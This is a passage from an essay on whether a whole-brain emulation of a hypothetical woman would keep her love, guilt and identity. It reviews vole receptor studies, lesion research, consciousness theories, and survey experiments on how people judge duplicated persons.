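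The fly's success is also limited evidence about humans because, as Mineault points out, fly brains are very alike and their wiring drives much of what they do, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. Mara came to love her brother through experience, so engineers would have to recover that love from the connections that experience adjusted. Very little of the human brain has been mapped. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers have fully checked 104 of about 16,000 cells in the cubic millimetre of human cortex they have mapped. Large computers can run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but these use simplified neurons and mainly show that the hardware can handle the scale.

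### Voles with and without the receptor

A neuron's response to a chemical signal depends on its receptors, the proteins that detect the signal. Most of the evidence that receptors matter for love comes from prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting pairs. To test for a bond, researchers let a vole live with a mate for a day or so, then tether the mate at one end of a cage and a stranger at the other. Over three hours, they time how long the vole huddles against each.

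In the 1990s Thomas Insel and colleagues found that prairie voles have many more receptors for the hormone oxytocin in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, than montane voles, which don't pair up. When Larry Young and colleagues (2001) blocked those receptors with a drug, female prairie voles stopped forming a preference for their mates. Miranda Lim and colleagues (2004) used a virus to add receptors for vasopressin, a related hormone, to one area of the forebrain in male meadow voles, which are normally promiscuous. The males began to prefer their partners.

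Prairie voles can bond without a working oxytocin receptor, which weakens the case from the earlier evidence that an emulation with perfect wiring but the wrong receptors might never bond with anybody. In 2023 Kristen Berendzen and colleagues used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to breed three lines of voles that lacked the working receptor. Males and females still preferred their mates to strangers, and the parents raised their young to weaning. The receptor does seem to help voles make friends quickly. Annaliese Beery's group reported in 2025 that voles without it took up to a week to form a preference for a peer, while ordinary voles took a day.

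Engineers may still need to include the receptor in a copy of Mara's brain. The edited voles had lacked it since conception, so their brains may have developed another way of bonding, but Mara's brain developed with the receptor. Deleting it from a model of her adult brain would be more like giving an adult vole the blocking drug, which did prevent bonding. The knockout study does show that attachment can't be reduced to a single molecule, and that a copy might be able to bond using different chemistry if it had time to adjust.

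These experiments also deal almost entirely with how bonds form, but Mara's bond with her brother is forty years old. A missing receptor might impair C's ability to make friends at work more than her existing feelings for him.

Hormones are a further difficulty because many come from outside the brain. DeVries and colleagues (1996) made prairie voles swim for three minutes before meeting a possible mate. The stress helped males form a bond but made it harder for females. Males without adrenal glands, which release stress hormones, were worse at forming bonds until the researchers gave them a replacement hormone. A scan that stops at the neck would not include the adrenal glands, so engineers would have to model what the glands send to the brain and when.

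Current emulations hardly attempt to model hormones and internal states. Eon Systems, which made a widely shared video of a virtual fly, admits in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) that hormonal changes, learning and internal states are largely missing. A real fly responds to the same taste differently depending on whether it is hungry or has mated. A thirsty fly extends its mouthparts to drink, but in Minnick and colleagues' model, the taste of water has no effect on the neuron that extends them.

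Mapping the receptors in a brain is hard too. Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but very little of its chemistry. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve it, and lets researchers tag particular proteins. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of one plan to upload people this way, says that if the plan fails, the most likely reason is that researchers couldn't tag enough kinds of protein in the cell membrane. Zanichelli and colleagues report that sensors for use in living brains exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of chemical signals that adjust how neurons behave.

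### Byrnes on where the drives come from

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), by Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, divides the brain into two systems. The "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex and amygdala, starts out more or less blank and builds up everything a person knows. The "Steering Subsystem", which consists mostly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, has circuits that the genes lay down, and it supplies basic drives such as hunger and the avoidance of pain. Byrnes thinks it also contains the social instincts, which give rise to compassion, friendship, spite, norm-following and the sense of justice.

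This raises a puzzle. Mara's cortex represents the fact that her brother is in trouble as a pattern of activity that she acquired over her lifetime, and no inborn circuit could have a list of such patterns. Byrnes proposes that four things connect them:

- Inborn detectors in the brainstem respond to simple signs of other people, such as faces, voices and ways of walking.
- Learning circuits, mostly in the striatum and amygdala, come to predict those inborn responses from a person's thoughts. Thinking about someone can then set off the same reaction as seeing them.
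- Involuntary attention ties the reaction to the right thought. Someone who notices a spider while daydreaming about a pop star learns to fear spiders because the spider interrupts the daydream.
- Thinking of another person briefly turns attention away from one's own bodily feelings. The steering circuits can then treat whatever feeling the cortex is representing as the *other* person's feeling.

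From these parts, Byrnes sketches a circuit that would make people enjoy the pleasure of those they like and the misery of those they hate. The same circuit would make them want to be liked, because it responds most strongly at moments such as eye contact, when the other person is often thinking about them. Byrnes sees this desire as central to following norms and seeking status. He calls the division into two systems "rock-solid" but regards the specific social circuits as speculative and "oversimplified at best".

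Even the confident part has consequences for copying. If it is right, a scan of Mara's cortex alone would contain everything she knows about her brother and very little of what makes her mind when he is ill. Zanichelli and colleagues' 90% threshold for a "whole brain" would not catch the omission. By Frederico Azevedo and colleagues' count (2009), about 99% of human neurons are in the cortex and cerebellum, so an emulation could qualify with no hypothalamus or brainstem at all. (Anyone who wanted to edit a copy's motives would presumably start with the same small regions.)

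Byrnes's theory also allows for a slower failure, because the steering circuits keep correcting the learned predictions. If an emulation copied the learned part well but simulated the steering circuits badly, C might feel a rush of warmth the first time her brother telephoned, then a little less each week as her brain learned that the expected response from those circuits never came. This is an extrapolation, and the theory would have to be right in some detail for it to happen, but it is a reason not to rely on how the copy behaves on the first day.

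### Knowing the rules without feeling them

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the brain behind the forehead, is strongly connected to the amygdala and hypothalamus and helps support a sense of justice. Damage there can alter that sense, though people often keep their intelligence and can still explain how one ought to behave.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Michael Koenigs and Daniel Tranel (2007) found that patients with this damage rejected unfair offers more often than other people did. Laura Moretti and colleagues (2009) found that this difference appeared when the patients would receive the money later, but not when the cash was in front of them. The patients may therefore have been less motivated by money they couldn't see, rather than stricter about fairness or more irritable.

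Guilt seems to be more impaired. Ian Krajbich and colleagues (2009) had similar patients play several games with money and estimated from their choices how much they disliked having less than others (envy) and having more (guilt). The patients were about as envious as other people but showed much less guilt. They gave away less and were less trustworthy when another player had trusted them.

Koenigs and colleagues (2007) also gave moral dilemmas to six patients with this damage, 12 with damage elsewhere and 12 healthy people. The groups gave similar answers to most of the dilemmas, but the six patients were much more willing to say yes to the hardest ones, such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers don't find and kill everyone in hiding.

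If an emulation modelled this region poorly, C might resent an unfair offer as much as Mara would, yet accept an overpayment that would have troubled Mara. Asking C about her principles wouldn't reveal the change. These patients are few, and damage from a tumour or a stroke is much cruder than an error in a model, so the studies can't show how accurate a model of the region would have to be. They do suggest that a person can lose one part of their sense of justice and keep the others.

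### A body to feel with

An emulation might have a robot body, a virtual body or no body. William James argued in the 1880s that emotions are largely the feeling of bodily changes, such as a racing heart. People with spinal cord injuries provide a partial test of this idea, because many signals from their bodies no longer reach their brains.

In 1966 the psychologist George Hohmann, who was paraplegic, reported on interviews with 25 men with spinal cord injuries. Most said they felt less anger and fear than before they were injured, and the men injured highest on the spine, who had the least bodily sensation, reported the largest losses. One man still shouted when he saw an injustice, but said his anger had lost its heat: "It's a mental kind of anger." But many of the men had become more sentimental, and came close to tears at partings.

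Later studies found a smaller loss. Kathleen Chwalisz, Ed Diener and Dennis Gallagher (1988) found that people with spinal injuries still reported strong emotions, some of them stronger than before the injury. Hohmann had asked the men to recall how they felt years earlier, when they were younger, so age and memory may explain part of the difference.

These studies are fairly reassuring about whether C would still love her family if she had a simplified body, but less so about how her anger would feel. After a spinal injury, though, hormones still reach the brain through the blood, the face still works, and the vagus nerve still carries signals from the heart and gut, because it doesn't pass through the spinal cord. A copy with no body would lose these too, and no patient has ever been in that position. Engineers could supply artificial signals, such as a heartbeat that speeds up when C is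 frightened. But they would have to decide how fast it should go, and a poor guess might leave her permanently calm or anxious.

Some of the McGovern researchers doubt that a bodiless copy would be worth having. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist there, says "I am my body as much as I am my thoughts". Her view is about what makes a life meaningful, but the fly experiment suggests a more mechanical reason to care about bodies. When Minnick and colleagues replayed a fly's own leg commands from a slightly different starting angle and ignored its senses, the fly found 2% of an arena's odour sources, compared with 94% when its senses were connected. Much of what looks like a drive in the brain may be a feedback loop through the body and the world. Affection probably depends on such loops too, since a hug is partly a response to being hugged.

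### Tests that could miss a lost attachment

Nobody knows which details matter, so one option is to build the copy and test her. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) defines fidelity as how closely the emulation's characteristics match the original person's, and proposes measuring it with a large battery of tests. Some would compare firing patterns in the simulated network with biological ones. Others would cover memory, planning, language, social understanding and helpful behaviour, along with personal memories that only the original would have. C's results should match Mara's even where Mara's are low, so if Mara was dyslexic, C should be too.

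They expect trade-offs because detail costs money. Halving the time step of a simulation roughly doubles the computing it needs, and companies might sell cheaper and more expensive versions of emulations. A company cutting costs would keep whatever the tests measured. If the standard battery had twenty tests of reasoning and one of affection, the company would probably cut the detail that affection depends on.

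The virtual fly shows how a test of behaviour can mislead. Eon Systems' fly walked, groomed itself and ate, but it used body controllers that other software had already trained to walk like a fly. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga told The Transmitter that a random network connected to the same body might have walked too. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, agreed that it was not a "full blown copy of a fly". The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a ready-made body can hide a brain model's mistakes, and that a proper test has to include examining the model's internals and checking for one individual's memories. Linssen and Koene both work at the foundation. Minnick and colleagues' shuffled network is a better control, because it had the same body and mostly failed. Even in that study, a hand-written rule steered the fly, and the connectome determined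 only how attractive or unattractive the smell was.

A robot body for C could easily come programmed with a warm smile and a good hug, and her brother might be delighted with it for months.

Memory tests wouldn't help him much either, as Capgras delusion shows. People with this condition recognise a close relative's face and remember their life together, but insist that the relative is an impostor. Hadyn Ellis and colleagues (1997) showed familiar and unfamiliar faces to five such patients while measuring changes in sweating. Most people respond more strongly to faces they know, but these patients didn't. One explanation is that they recognise the face without the usual feeling of familiarity, and the delusion is their attempt to make sense of that. A copy with the same condition could correctly answer every question about her past with her brother and still believe he was an impostor.

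So a battery that could detect a lost attachment would have to include some unusual tests:

| What C might have lost | What she could still do | What might reveal the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards her brother in particular | Name him and describe their childhood | Her bodily response to his voice, compared with a stranger's |
| Guilt | Explain why cheating is wrong | How she divides real money when she believes nobody will find out |
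| The ability to form new bonds | Pass every test on the first day | Whether she prefers a new companion after several weeks together |
| The process that keeps an old bond going | Show normal warmth at first | The same tests again after a month and after a year |

The test of bodily response works only if the copy has a body, or a simulation of one, that can sweat. Every test requires Mara's results from before the scan, preferably from several days, since people are kinder on some days than others.

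Linssen and Koene recommend testing immediately after the upload. They expect needs, desires and personality to shift once someone has left a biological body, which would make later comparisons hard to interpret. This is a reasonable way to judge the scan, but an immediate test would miss an attachment that fades later because of a faulty simulated hypothalamus. If the scan left Mara unharmed, the clinic could test her alongside C every year. It still couldn't tell whether a growing gap between their results came from a modelling error or from C being turned away from a graduation. The clinic might be able to separate the two explanations by running a second copy on a more detailed model and giving both copies the same experiences.

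Linssen and Koene call a comprehensive battery of tests necessary but not sufficient. Relatives might notice a change in a copy before any test did, as caregivers of people with some dementias do. But they might also be reacting to the copy's robot body rather than to a change in its mind.

### Whether the copy would feel anything

All these tests measure what C does or what happens inside her when she does it. Some philosophers and scientists think she could pass all of them and feel nothing.

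Functionalists think a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, such as being caused by an insult and causing a wish to answer back. On this view, C has the same feelings as Mara if C's states play the same roles as hers. Chalmers argues for a similar conclusion by imagining a patient whose neurons are gradually replaced with chips. Her behaviour never changes. If chips can't support consciousness, her experience must either vanish at a single chip or fade while she sincerely reports that it is as vivid as ever. Chalmers finds both implausible, but someone who thinks living tissue is essential can accept the fading, however strange. The argument also assumes that the chips do everything relevant that neurons do, which a simplified emulation would not.

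Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, reject the whole approach. They imagine that a machine begging for its life and a premature baby's incubator share one plug, and only one can stay on. They think it is right to unplug the machine, because only the baby is a subject of experience.

Their reason is a theory they call biological idealism. It holds that experience is fundamental to reality, not produced by matter, and that an individual subject exists only where there is a living body that keeps itself going. They compare ordinary experiences, such as seeing red, to waves on a pool, where the pool is the continuous process of being alive, which goes on even in dreamless sleep. In their view, a computer may imitate the experiences but lacks the living process beneath them. They are writing about AI, but the argument would also apply to C, an emulation that doesn't metabolise or maintain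 itself and runs on power from the clinic.

This view explains why the body seems so important to feeling, and it doesn't have to say how lifeless matter comes to have experiences. But it depends mostly on the requirement of a living body, which someone could reject while accepting that experience is fundamental. Every conscious being we know of is alive, but each also has a nervous system with a certain organisation, so these cases can't show which of the two matters. Bekkers and Ciaunica themselves say that evidence alone can't settle which metaphysical theory is true. Lienkaemper says that no theory of consciousness is complete enough to make anyone trust a test for it, and that a test that worked on human brains might not work on machines.

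Most specialists who have estimated the odds side with the functionalists on this point. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, including AI researchers, philosophers and forecasters. Their median estimate was an 88% chance that some brain simulation could in principle have subjective experience, compared with 70% for machine-learning systems such as chatbots. They were much less confident that anyone would build such a simulation soon, and their median estimate was only a 15% chance that the first conscious computer system would be a brain simulation.

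Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who already take digital minds seriously. They also cite a 2020 survey in which functionalism about consciousness was the most popular view among philosophers of mind, but only about 36% accepted or leaned towards it. The 88% figure is for the best brain simulation anyone could ever make, so it is little evidence about an early model with guessed receptor densities and no adrenal glands.

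Even if C felt nothing, what led her to look after her brother would still matter. She might do it because she remembers promising to and believes in keeping promises. Or she might do it because his troubles hold her attention, interrupt her other plans and make her look for ways to help him. A functionalist would say the second kind of copy cares, and a biological idealist would call it a very good imitation of caring, but even the idealist could tell it apart from the first. Both copies would bring his shopping on Sunday, but the one acting on principle might not notice that he had stopped eating.

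## What people say when asked about duplicated persons

Even if C passed every test the clinic devised, her brother might still say she wasn't his sister. Psychologists and philosophers have studied how people judge such cases by telling them stories about imaginary accidents and operations. Most of the participants were Americans answering online for a small payment, and only some of the stories involve a duplicate, so applying the answers to Mara takes some care.

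### Losing a conscience or a memory

In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked people whether someone who had changed in one respect was still the same person. In one case, a man could remember nothing from before an accident but otherwise thought and acted as he always had. Across five experiments, people said that changes in moral traits, such as honesty and empathy, altered who someone was more than changes in memories, preferences or desires did. A year later, Strohminger and Nichols reported a study of patients with dementia and similar diseases. Whether families still saw a patient as the same person depended strongly on whether the patient's moral character had changed.

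People might therefore more readily accept a copy who had forgotten much of Mara's childhood than one who remembered all of it but no longer felt guilt.

Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected in 2018 that people in these studies were talking about similarity, not identity. A woman who says her husband came home from the war a different man still thinks he is the man she married. In English, "the same person" can mean either, but Lithuanian has a separate phrase for each. When Renatas Berniūnas and Vilius Dranseika made clear to Lithuanian participants which sense they meant, more of them agreed that someone who had lost his memories was still the same person.

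Debts offer another way to test the objection, since a person who has merely changed still owes money. Protzko, Tobia and colleagues (2023), in *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?*, told 289 people about J—, who borrows $10,000 and gets a speeding ticket on the way home from the bank. A piece of construction equipment later falls on J—'s head, and surgeons replace the damaged part of the brain with stock tissue. In half the stories J— has since forgotten how to swim, and in the other half J— has lost all moral conscience.

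People thought losing a conscience changed J— far more than forgetting how to swim. But 87% said that J— still had to repay the loan, and 92% that J— still had to pay the ticket, whichever J— had lost. So people can call someone a completely different person and still hold that person to earlier debts and fines, much as Starmans and Bloom would expect. The study doesn't show whether they would excuse someone with total amnesia, because J— had forgotten only how to swim. More than a third of the participants failed an attention check, although including them doesn't seem to have affected the result.

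In *The moral self and moral duties*, Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020) asked instead what people would owe to someone who had changed. Each of 290 participants thought of a person close to them, such as a parent, spouse or friend, and considered a story in which a mad scientist swaps that person's brain with a stranger's. Both people then fall ill, and there is only enough medicine for one. The table shows what participants said about the patient with their loved one's brain and the stranger's body.

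| Effect of the operation on the mind | "This is my loved one" | Would save this patient | Would save neither patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 76% | 81% | 7% |
| All memories lost | 63% | 86% | 5% |
| Conscience lost | 51% | 67% | 23% |

The row for lost memories is the most interesting one for copies, because at least 23% of those participants would have saved a patient they hadn't picked out as their loved one. C's brother might likewise help her without ever agreeing that she was Mara.

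The special importance of conscience is less certain. In a second study, 288 people chose which patient they would take home and nurse until death. When the patient's mind was unchanged, 76% chose the one with their loved one's brain. That fell to 61% when the memories were gone and to nearly the same level, 63%, when the conscience was gone. The three groups also didn't differ in which patient they called the real one, and Everett and colleagues couldn't explain why the earlier result didn't replicate.

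In their description of a lost conscience, the patients lose more than their morals. They no longer care about the people they used to care about, and feel nothing when the scientist threatens to torture them. Some participants may have been reacting to this loss of love. If so, C has an advantage with the family as long as the scan has preserved her affection for them.

### Who pays after a brain swap

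People might have held J— to the loan because J— kept the same body. To separate body from mind, Protzko and colleagues told 300 people about Jane, who owes $2,000, and Anne, a stranger. The two women crash their cars, surgeons swap their brains, and both wake up. The bank can take the money from the account Jane had before the crash, Anne's account, both or neither.

Of the 257 people who thought the debt still existed, 50% took all of it from Jane's old account and 21% took all of it from Anne's. Another 9% split it equally, and the rest divided it some other way. In some versions the $2,000 was a promise to a charity or a tax penalty, but this made no clear difference. Protzko and colleagues conclude that half of these people thought the debt stayed with the body.

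But the question has a weakness, because someone who believes that Jane now lives in Anne's body may also believe that Jane still owns her old account, and would then take the money from it as well. Some of the 50% may therefore have thought that Jane went where her mind went.

A larger study avoids this problem for at least one of its questions. Protzko and colleagues recruited 1,500 adults who resembled the US population. They read about John, who has cheated on his taxes and faces a $2,000 fine and 20 months in prison when surgeons swap his brain with Adam's. The prison question asked how many months to give "John's body with Adam's brain in it" and how many to give Adam's body with John's brain. To check that people understood the swap, the researchers asked which patient would know John's PIN and which would remember his spouse's birthday, and 77% got both right. Their answers were:

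| Question | Entirely the patient with the mind | Entirely the patient with the body | Any other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the fine? | 35% | 26% | 39% |
| Who goes to jail? | 41% | 11% | 48% |
| Who drives the car? | 25% | 13% | 62% |
| Who sleeps with the spouse? | 26% | 21% | 53% |

On every question, more people choose the mind than the body, but never a majority. The gap is widest for prison, the question closest to Locke's concern with who deserves punishment, and narrowest for the marriage. This fits Shoemaker and Tobia's suspicion that our practical concerns about a person don't all depend on the same relation.

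Unlike copying, a brain swap leaves one patient with Jane's mind and another with her body, and people disagree about which one to treat as Jane. After Mara's scan, the woman on the table has both Mara's mind and her body, so people who judge by the mind and people who judge by the body could all send her the bill. C and D have Mara's mind in new bodies. People who judge by the body would presumably ask nothing of them, while people who judge by the mind would have three candidates, a problem that no participant in these studies had to solve. If the scan had killed Mara, people who judge by the body could have charged only her estate.

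The disagreement looks systematic rather than random. In another sample of 1,500, people who believed in hidden essences were more likely to say that whoever had the original body should pay. (One item on the essences scale says that a heart transplant from a violent criminal could make someone a little more violent.) People who believed that the mind is separate from the brain were also more likely to say this, perhaps because they thought a soul stayed in the body when the brain was removed. More educated people were slightly more likely to say that whoever had the original mind could use the rest of a gym membership. It made no consistent difference whether the story described a brain swap or a body swap.

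Protzko and colleagues then put the case to 679 members of the public and to 576 lawyers, accountants and bank managers, whose work involves other people's obligations. The professionals assigned both the fine and a contract to work 40 hours a week to the body more than the public did, although they were better educated and believed less in essences, which might have led one to expect them to favor the mind. They were also more likely to say that John himself was in the recovery room with his old body (40%, against 32% of the public). The three professions didn't differ.

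One likely reason is that a bank can check a person's face, fingerprints and address, whereas a claim to have somebody's mind is hard to verify. That gives Mara's creditor a reason to pursue the woman on the table. It is less helpful after a destructive scan, when the only person left to pursue has a body that no bank has on file.

### Which part of a person people follow

Woike, Collard and Hood (2020), in *Putting your money where your self is*, wanted to measure "closeness" in the closest continuer theory, Nozick's rule that someone survives as whoever is closest to them, if anyone is close enough. Their 1,525 participants imagined a hyperspace accident from which two people would emerge in their place. The study split each participant into five parts: body and appearance, personality and psychology, memory and knowledge, friends, and possessions. Each part went to one of the two people,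 and the other got a random stranger's version. Each participant saw only one of the 32 possible combinations.

In the first study, 704 people divided $100,000 of compensation between the two persons. The most common answer was an equal split. On average, people gave more to whoever had their memory or their psychology, and these two factors counted about equally. The other three factors made no reliable difference. But some participants were trying to be fair, and 87 gave money to make up for what a person had lost, so the sums are only a rough guide to whom people took to be themselves.

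In the second study, 821 people chose which of the two should receive an inheritance from a distant relative. Sharing was not an option because nobody could divide or sell the inheritance. The table shows how much each inherited part multiplied a person's odds of being chosen.

| Part inherited | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Memory and knowledge | 9.52 |
| Personality and psychology | 3.73 |
| Body and appearance | 1.58 |
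| Friends | 1.45 |
| Possessions | 1.18 (possibly chance) |

The last four figures multiply to about 10, so memory alone counted for almost as much as everything else combined. On the fitted model, someone with only the memories would have about a 47% chance of being chosen over a rival who had everything else. Friends counted for much less than memory, but if they came along with the memories, the chance would rise to about 56%.

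The figure for friends is especially relevant to copies because other people control whether a copy keeps them. C wakes up with Mara's memory and personality regardless of what others think, but Mara's friends can decide not to see C. These results suggest that most people would see C's claim to be Mara as only slightly weaker if those friends dropped her. When asked directly, though, some groups of participants rated friends as important to who a person is, while others gave them little weight.

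Woike and colleagues also asked how much other things matter to whether someone is the same person. Among relationships, family ranked first, ahead of friends, and colleagues ranked much lower. Moral values ranked below memory and personality, which conflicts with the findings of Strohminger and Nichols. This may be because participants in the first study pictured someone with a stranger's memories or values, while those in the second pictured someone who had forgotten things or lost their conscience. Having a stranger's memories is a greater loss than forgetting things, but a stranger's values are probably decent enough, and so less alarming than having no conscience.

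Religion scored well below moral values. Nationality and occupation also scored low, and possessions came last. So most people seem to think that Mara would still be Mara if she changed her nationality or her religion. But a copy wouldn't necessarily care less about either, since people can be ready to die for a country without thinking that emigrating would make them someone else.

In this experiment the memories always go to one person and not the other, but all three women have Mara's memories and personality. The two strongest considerations therefore can't help anyone choose between them. If the remaining weights still applied, which is a stretch, the woman on the table would be the favourite over C by only about 1.6 to 1, because she has the body, the friends and the possessions. (The figures for those three multiply to about 2.7, but that is how much the odds change when all three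 pass from one person to the other. Starting from an even choice, the favourite's odds are the square root of that.)

### One man on two planets

Nobody in those stories had to choose between exact duplicates, but Weaver and Turri asked about duplicates directly in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*. Philosophers from Williams to Parfit had assumed that everyone accepts a "one-person-one-place rule", under which nobody can be in two places at once. Weaver and Turri tested this assumption with a story about a man called Derek, who is lonely on Earth and wants to see his wife on Venus and his mother on Mars. A machine scans him, and at the same instant a man built from the scan steps out on each planet and gets a hug, while Derek's house on Earth is now empty.

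Of the 50 people who read this version, 70% said that Derek hugged both his wife and his mother. When asked where he was, 56% ticked both Venus and Mars. Results were similar in a version where doctors put each half of Derek's brain into a new body, with 73% saying that he hugged both women.

Weaver and Turri then ran versions without the affectionate relatives, who might have influenced the answers. In these versions, Derek needs a shirt from Venus and trousers from Mars. Around 80% of participants said that he fetched both, even when each man rested on his planet for a week, and 77% said so when the men also gained or lost weight there.

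These later stories all end with the two men stepping back into the machine and one man emerging on Earth with the whole outfit. Parfit had already allowed that one person might divide his mind to try two approaches to an exam question, then reunite it to write down the answer. He thought the reunion was part of why we say that only one person was involved. Mara's copies don't merge. In the two experiments where the men stay apart, the story stops at the hug, before they have had time to become different. Weaver and Turri point out that they didn't test what people would say if the two men developed different beliefs, preferences and memories, as C and D will.

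De Freitas and Rips (2024), in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, doubted that people really think of one person as two. Their first experiment is the closest in this literature to Mara's scan. In the scenario, scientists make a perfect copy of you while you are still alive, the copy wakes up, and you have to say who is you. Among people who weren't told how this felt to the copy, 87% chose the original and the other 13% chose both.

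Most people did not identify as the copy even when the original was killed. In a version where the scientists kill you just before the copy wakes, 11% said they were the copy, 13% said they were both, and the rest said they were the dead original or neither. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes their family will accept a destructive upload, but the scientists in the story commit murder, which may have made people less willing to accept the copy.

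Describing the copy's point of view helped much more. Some participants read that waking up as the copy felt just like being themselves, except that they had switched bodies, and that they could hardly believe they had just been in the old one. When the original died, 29% of these participants chose the copy and 32% chose both.

De Freitas and Rips also asked people who was "you" at two points in an imagined case, first after the original died and again after the original was revived. The share choosing the copy fell from 32% to 16%. Of those who had first chosen the copy, 41% now said both, 34% stayed with the copy and 23% switched to the original. Nozick's rule would predict the switch to the original, since the copy was the closest continuer only while the original was dead. But more of this group said "both", which his rule rules out.

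When De Freitas and Rips repeated the story in which Derek divides and leaves no original behind, they got an answer much like Weaver and Turri's: 62% said that both men were Derek. They asked another group which of the men could get into bed with Derek's wife that night, expecting people to hesitate once something real was at stake. But 57% still said both. De Freitas and Rips treat the drop as a sign that people don't fully mean it when they say both are Derek. A fall of five percentage points seems weak support for that, and the more striking result is that most people extended the marriage to two husbands. (The word "can" may have led a few to answer a question about opportunity instead of rights.)

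Their last experiment asked people to imagine being in two houses at once and then to pick a drawing of what they had pictured. Only 26% chose two separate consciousnesses. The others had pictured a single mind that watched a split screen, flipped back and forth or saw one scene laid over the other. But they agreed at least as strongly as the 26% that they existed in both houses. De Freitas and Rips conclude that people's claims to be in two places don't come from an ability to picture it. They acknowledge that people can believe things they can't picture, since people accept that there could be four dimensions. The result suggests that Mara would have trouble imagining Tuesday morning as all three women at once, even if she were convinced she would be all of them.

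Together, these experiments suggest that people's judgments depend heavily on whether an original remains. Mara is still alive on the table, so most people would probably say that she is Mara and that C and D are copies. If the scan had left only two equal copies, a majority might accept both as Mara, at least at first.

### Philosophers and people who preserve brains

Philosophers disagree even about cases with only one successor. In the PhilPapers surveys, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers whether someone survives a teletransporter that destroys the body and builds a new one from different matter. In 2009, about 36% accepted or leaned towards survival and 31% towards death. In 2020, 35.2% chose survival, 40.1% chose death, and 7.5% said there was no fact of the matter. The two surveys covered somewhat different groups of philosophers, so the rise in "death"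 answers may not mean that anyone changed their mind. In 2020 they also asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, and just over half chose death while a little over a quarter chose survival.

People who work on preserving bodies for future revival are much more hopeful. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 22 of them, out of 46 invited. Asked about a full, optimal emulation, 59% mostly or fully expected it to be genuine revival with continuity of experience, and another 14% leaned that way. Five (23%) leaned against this view or rejected it, and one was unsure.

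This is weak evidence that uploads survive. The practitioners' expertise is in freezing and chemically fixing tissue, which doesn't bear on whether an emulation would be the same person. They also have reason to hope it would be, since they rated emulation as the most likely way to revive anyone preserved by 2025. And the sample is tiny. Even among people who have arranged for their own preservation, an earlier survey found that only about half thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

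The practitioners' answers are more useful as a hint about who would be copied first. People who think uploading is death would mostly avoid it, at least while healthy, so the early copies would come disproportionately from people who already believed that a copy would be them.

### From stories to forecasts

We may not learn much about what people believe from stories this strange. In 1970, Bernard Williams pointed out that readers' answers to two of them seem to contradict each other. If surgeons move a man's memories and character into another body, readers tend to say he has gone with them. If surgeons wipe his memories and then hurt his body, readers tend to say he will feel the pain. The first answer implies that he needs his psychology to survive, but the second implies that he can survive without it.

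When Nichols and Michael Bruno tried cases of the first kind, agreement that the man survived averaged 5.95 on a scale from 0 to 9 when his psychology was preserved and 4.09 when it wasn't, a modest difference. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* describes a fuller test. Its first experiment had 733 participants, after another 784 were excluded for not following instructions or failing checks. The test found no contradiction, and the best explanation of the answers was that people require very little for someone to count as surviving.

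That is some reason to trust such judgments, though the stories in that test involve moving or altering one man's brain, never duplicating him. Half of the paid sample was excluded for failing to follow a story about one patient, so it is hard to know how much thought people give to stories about two.

These answers support some cautious predictions about how others would treat copies. While the original is alive, most people would probably regard her as the real Mara, and a bank would probably seek the money from her. People would be more generous to a copy if no original survived, and more generous still if they had heard the copy describe waking up. A copy who talked to her relatives might therefore win over some who had firmly rejected copies in a questionnaire. The effect could fade as C and D grew apart, but no one in these experiments judged copies who had lived separate lives for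 years.

The experiments provide less evidence about how copies would see themselves. The nearest evidence is that people's answers changed when they took the copy's point of view, which C will have without needing to imagine it. But she will also wake up with Mara's opinions. One of the practitioners who answered McKenzie and colleagues remarked that "Identity is as identity does". A faithful emulation of someone who was keen on uploading would be keen on it too, while an emulation of someone with philosophical doubts would be distressed to learn what it was. If Mara thought on Sunday that a copy would be an impostor, C may think on Tuesday that she is an impostor herself.

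If the first copies are mostly enthusiasts, there could be a good deal of conflict. They would sincerely claim to be the people they remember being, while most people around them would say that the original was someone else. Many philosophers would disagree with the copies too, but the copies would probably care more about what their families thought.

These answers don't settle what anyone owes. According to the duplication proof, the men on Venus and Mars can't both be numerically identical to Derek, however many people say they are. The bankers' preference for bodies may be a sound policy for collecting debts, but it doesn't show that the person in the body borrowed anything. The same sample of Americans gave the prison sentence to the mind far more often than to the body but was almost evenly divided over the spouse. A judge who wanted to follow public opinion would therefore still need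 a reason to apply one answer rather than the other to a case the public never considered.

Majority opinion carries more weight when a relationship consists partly of other people's acceptance. If all of Mara's friends decide that C isn't their friend, they can't be wrong about that in the way they could be wrong about who took out a loan, though they might still owe C an explanation.

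## Twins, look-alikes and group experiments

If Mara's friends turn C away, D may be the only person who knows how it feels, because D has lost the same friends. The two copies might become devoted to each other or find each other hard to bear. No one has seen two copies meet, but researchers have studied identical twins, strangers who look alike, and people assigned to groups in experiments.

### Hamilton's rule

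In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how natural selection can favour an animal that harms its own prospects to help a relative. A gene for helping can spread when

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is what the helper loses and *b* is what the relative gains, both measured in offspring. Relatedness, *r*, is roughly the share of genes the two have in common through recent descent. As Jones (2025) explains in *Extraordinary siblings*, it is 0.5 for full siblings and 0.125 for cousins. So a gene that leads a woman to have one fewer child can spread if her sister has more than two extra children as a result, or her cousin more than eight.

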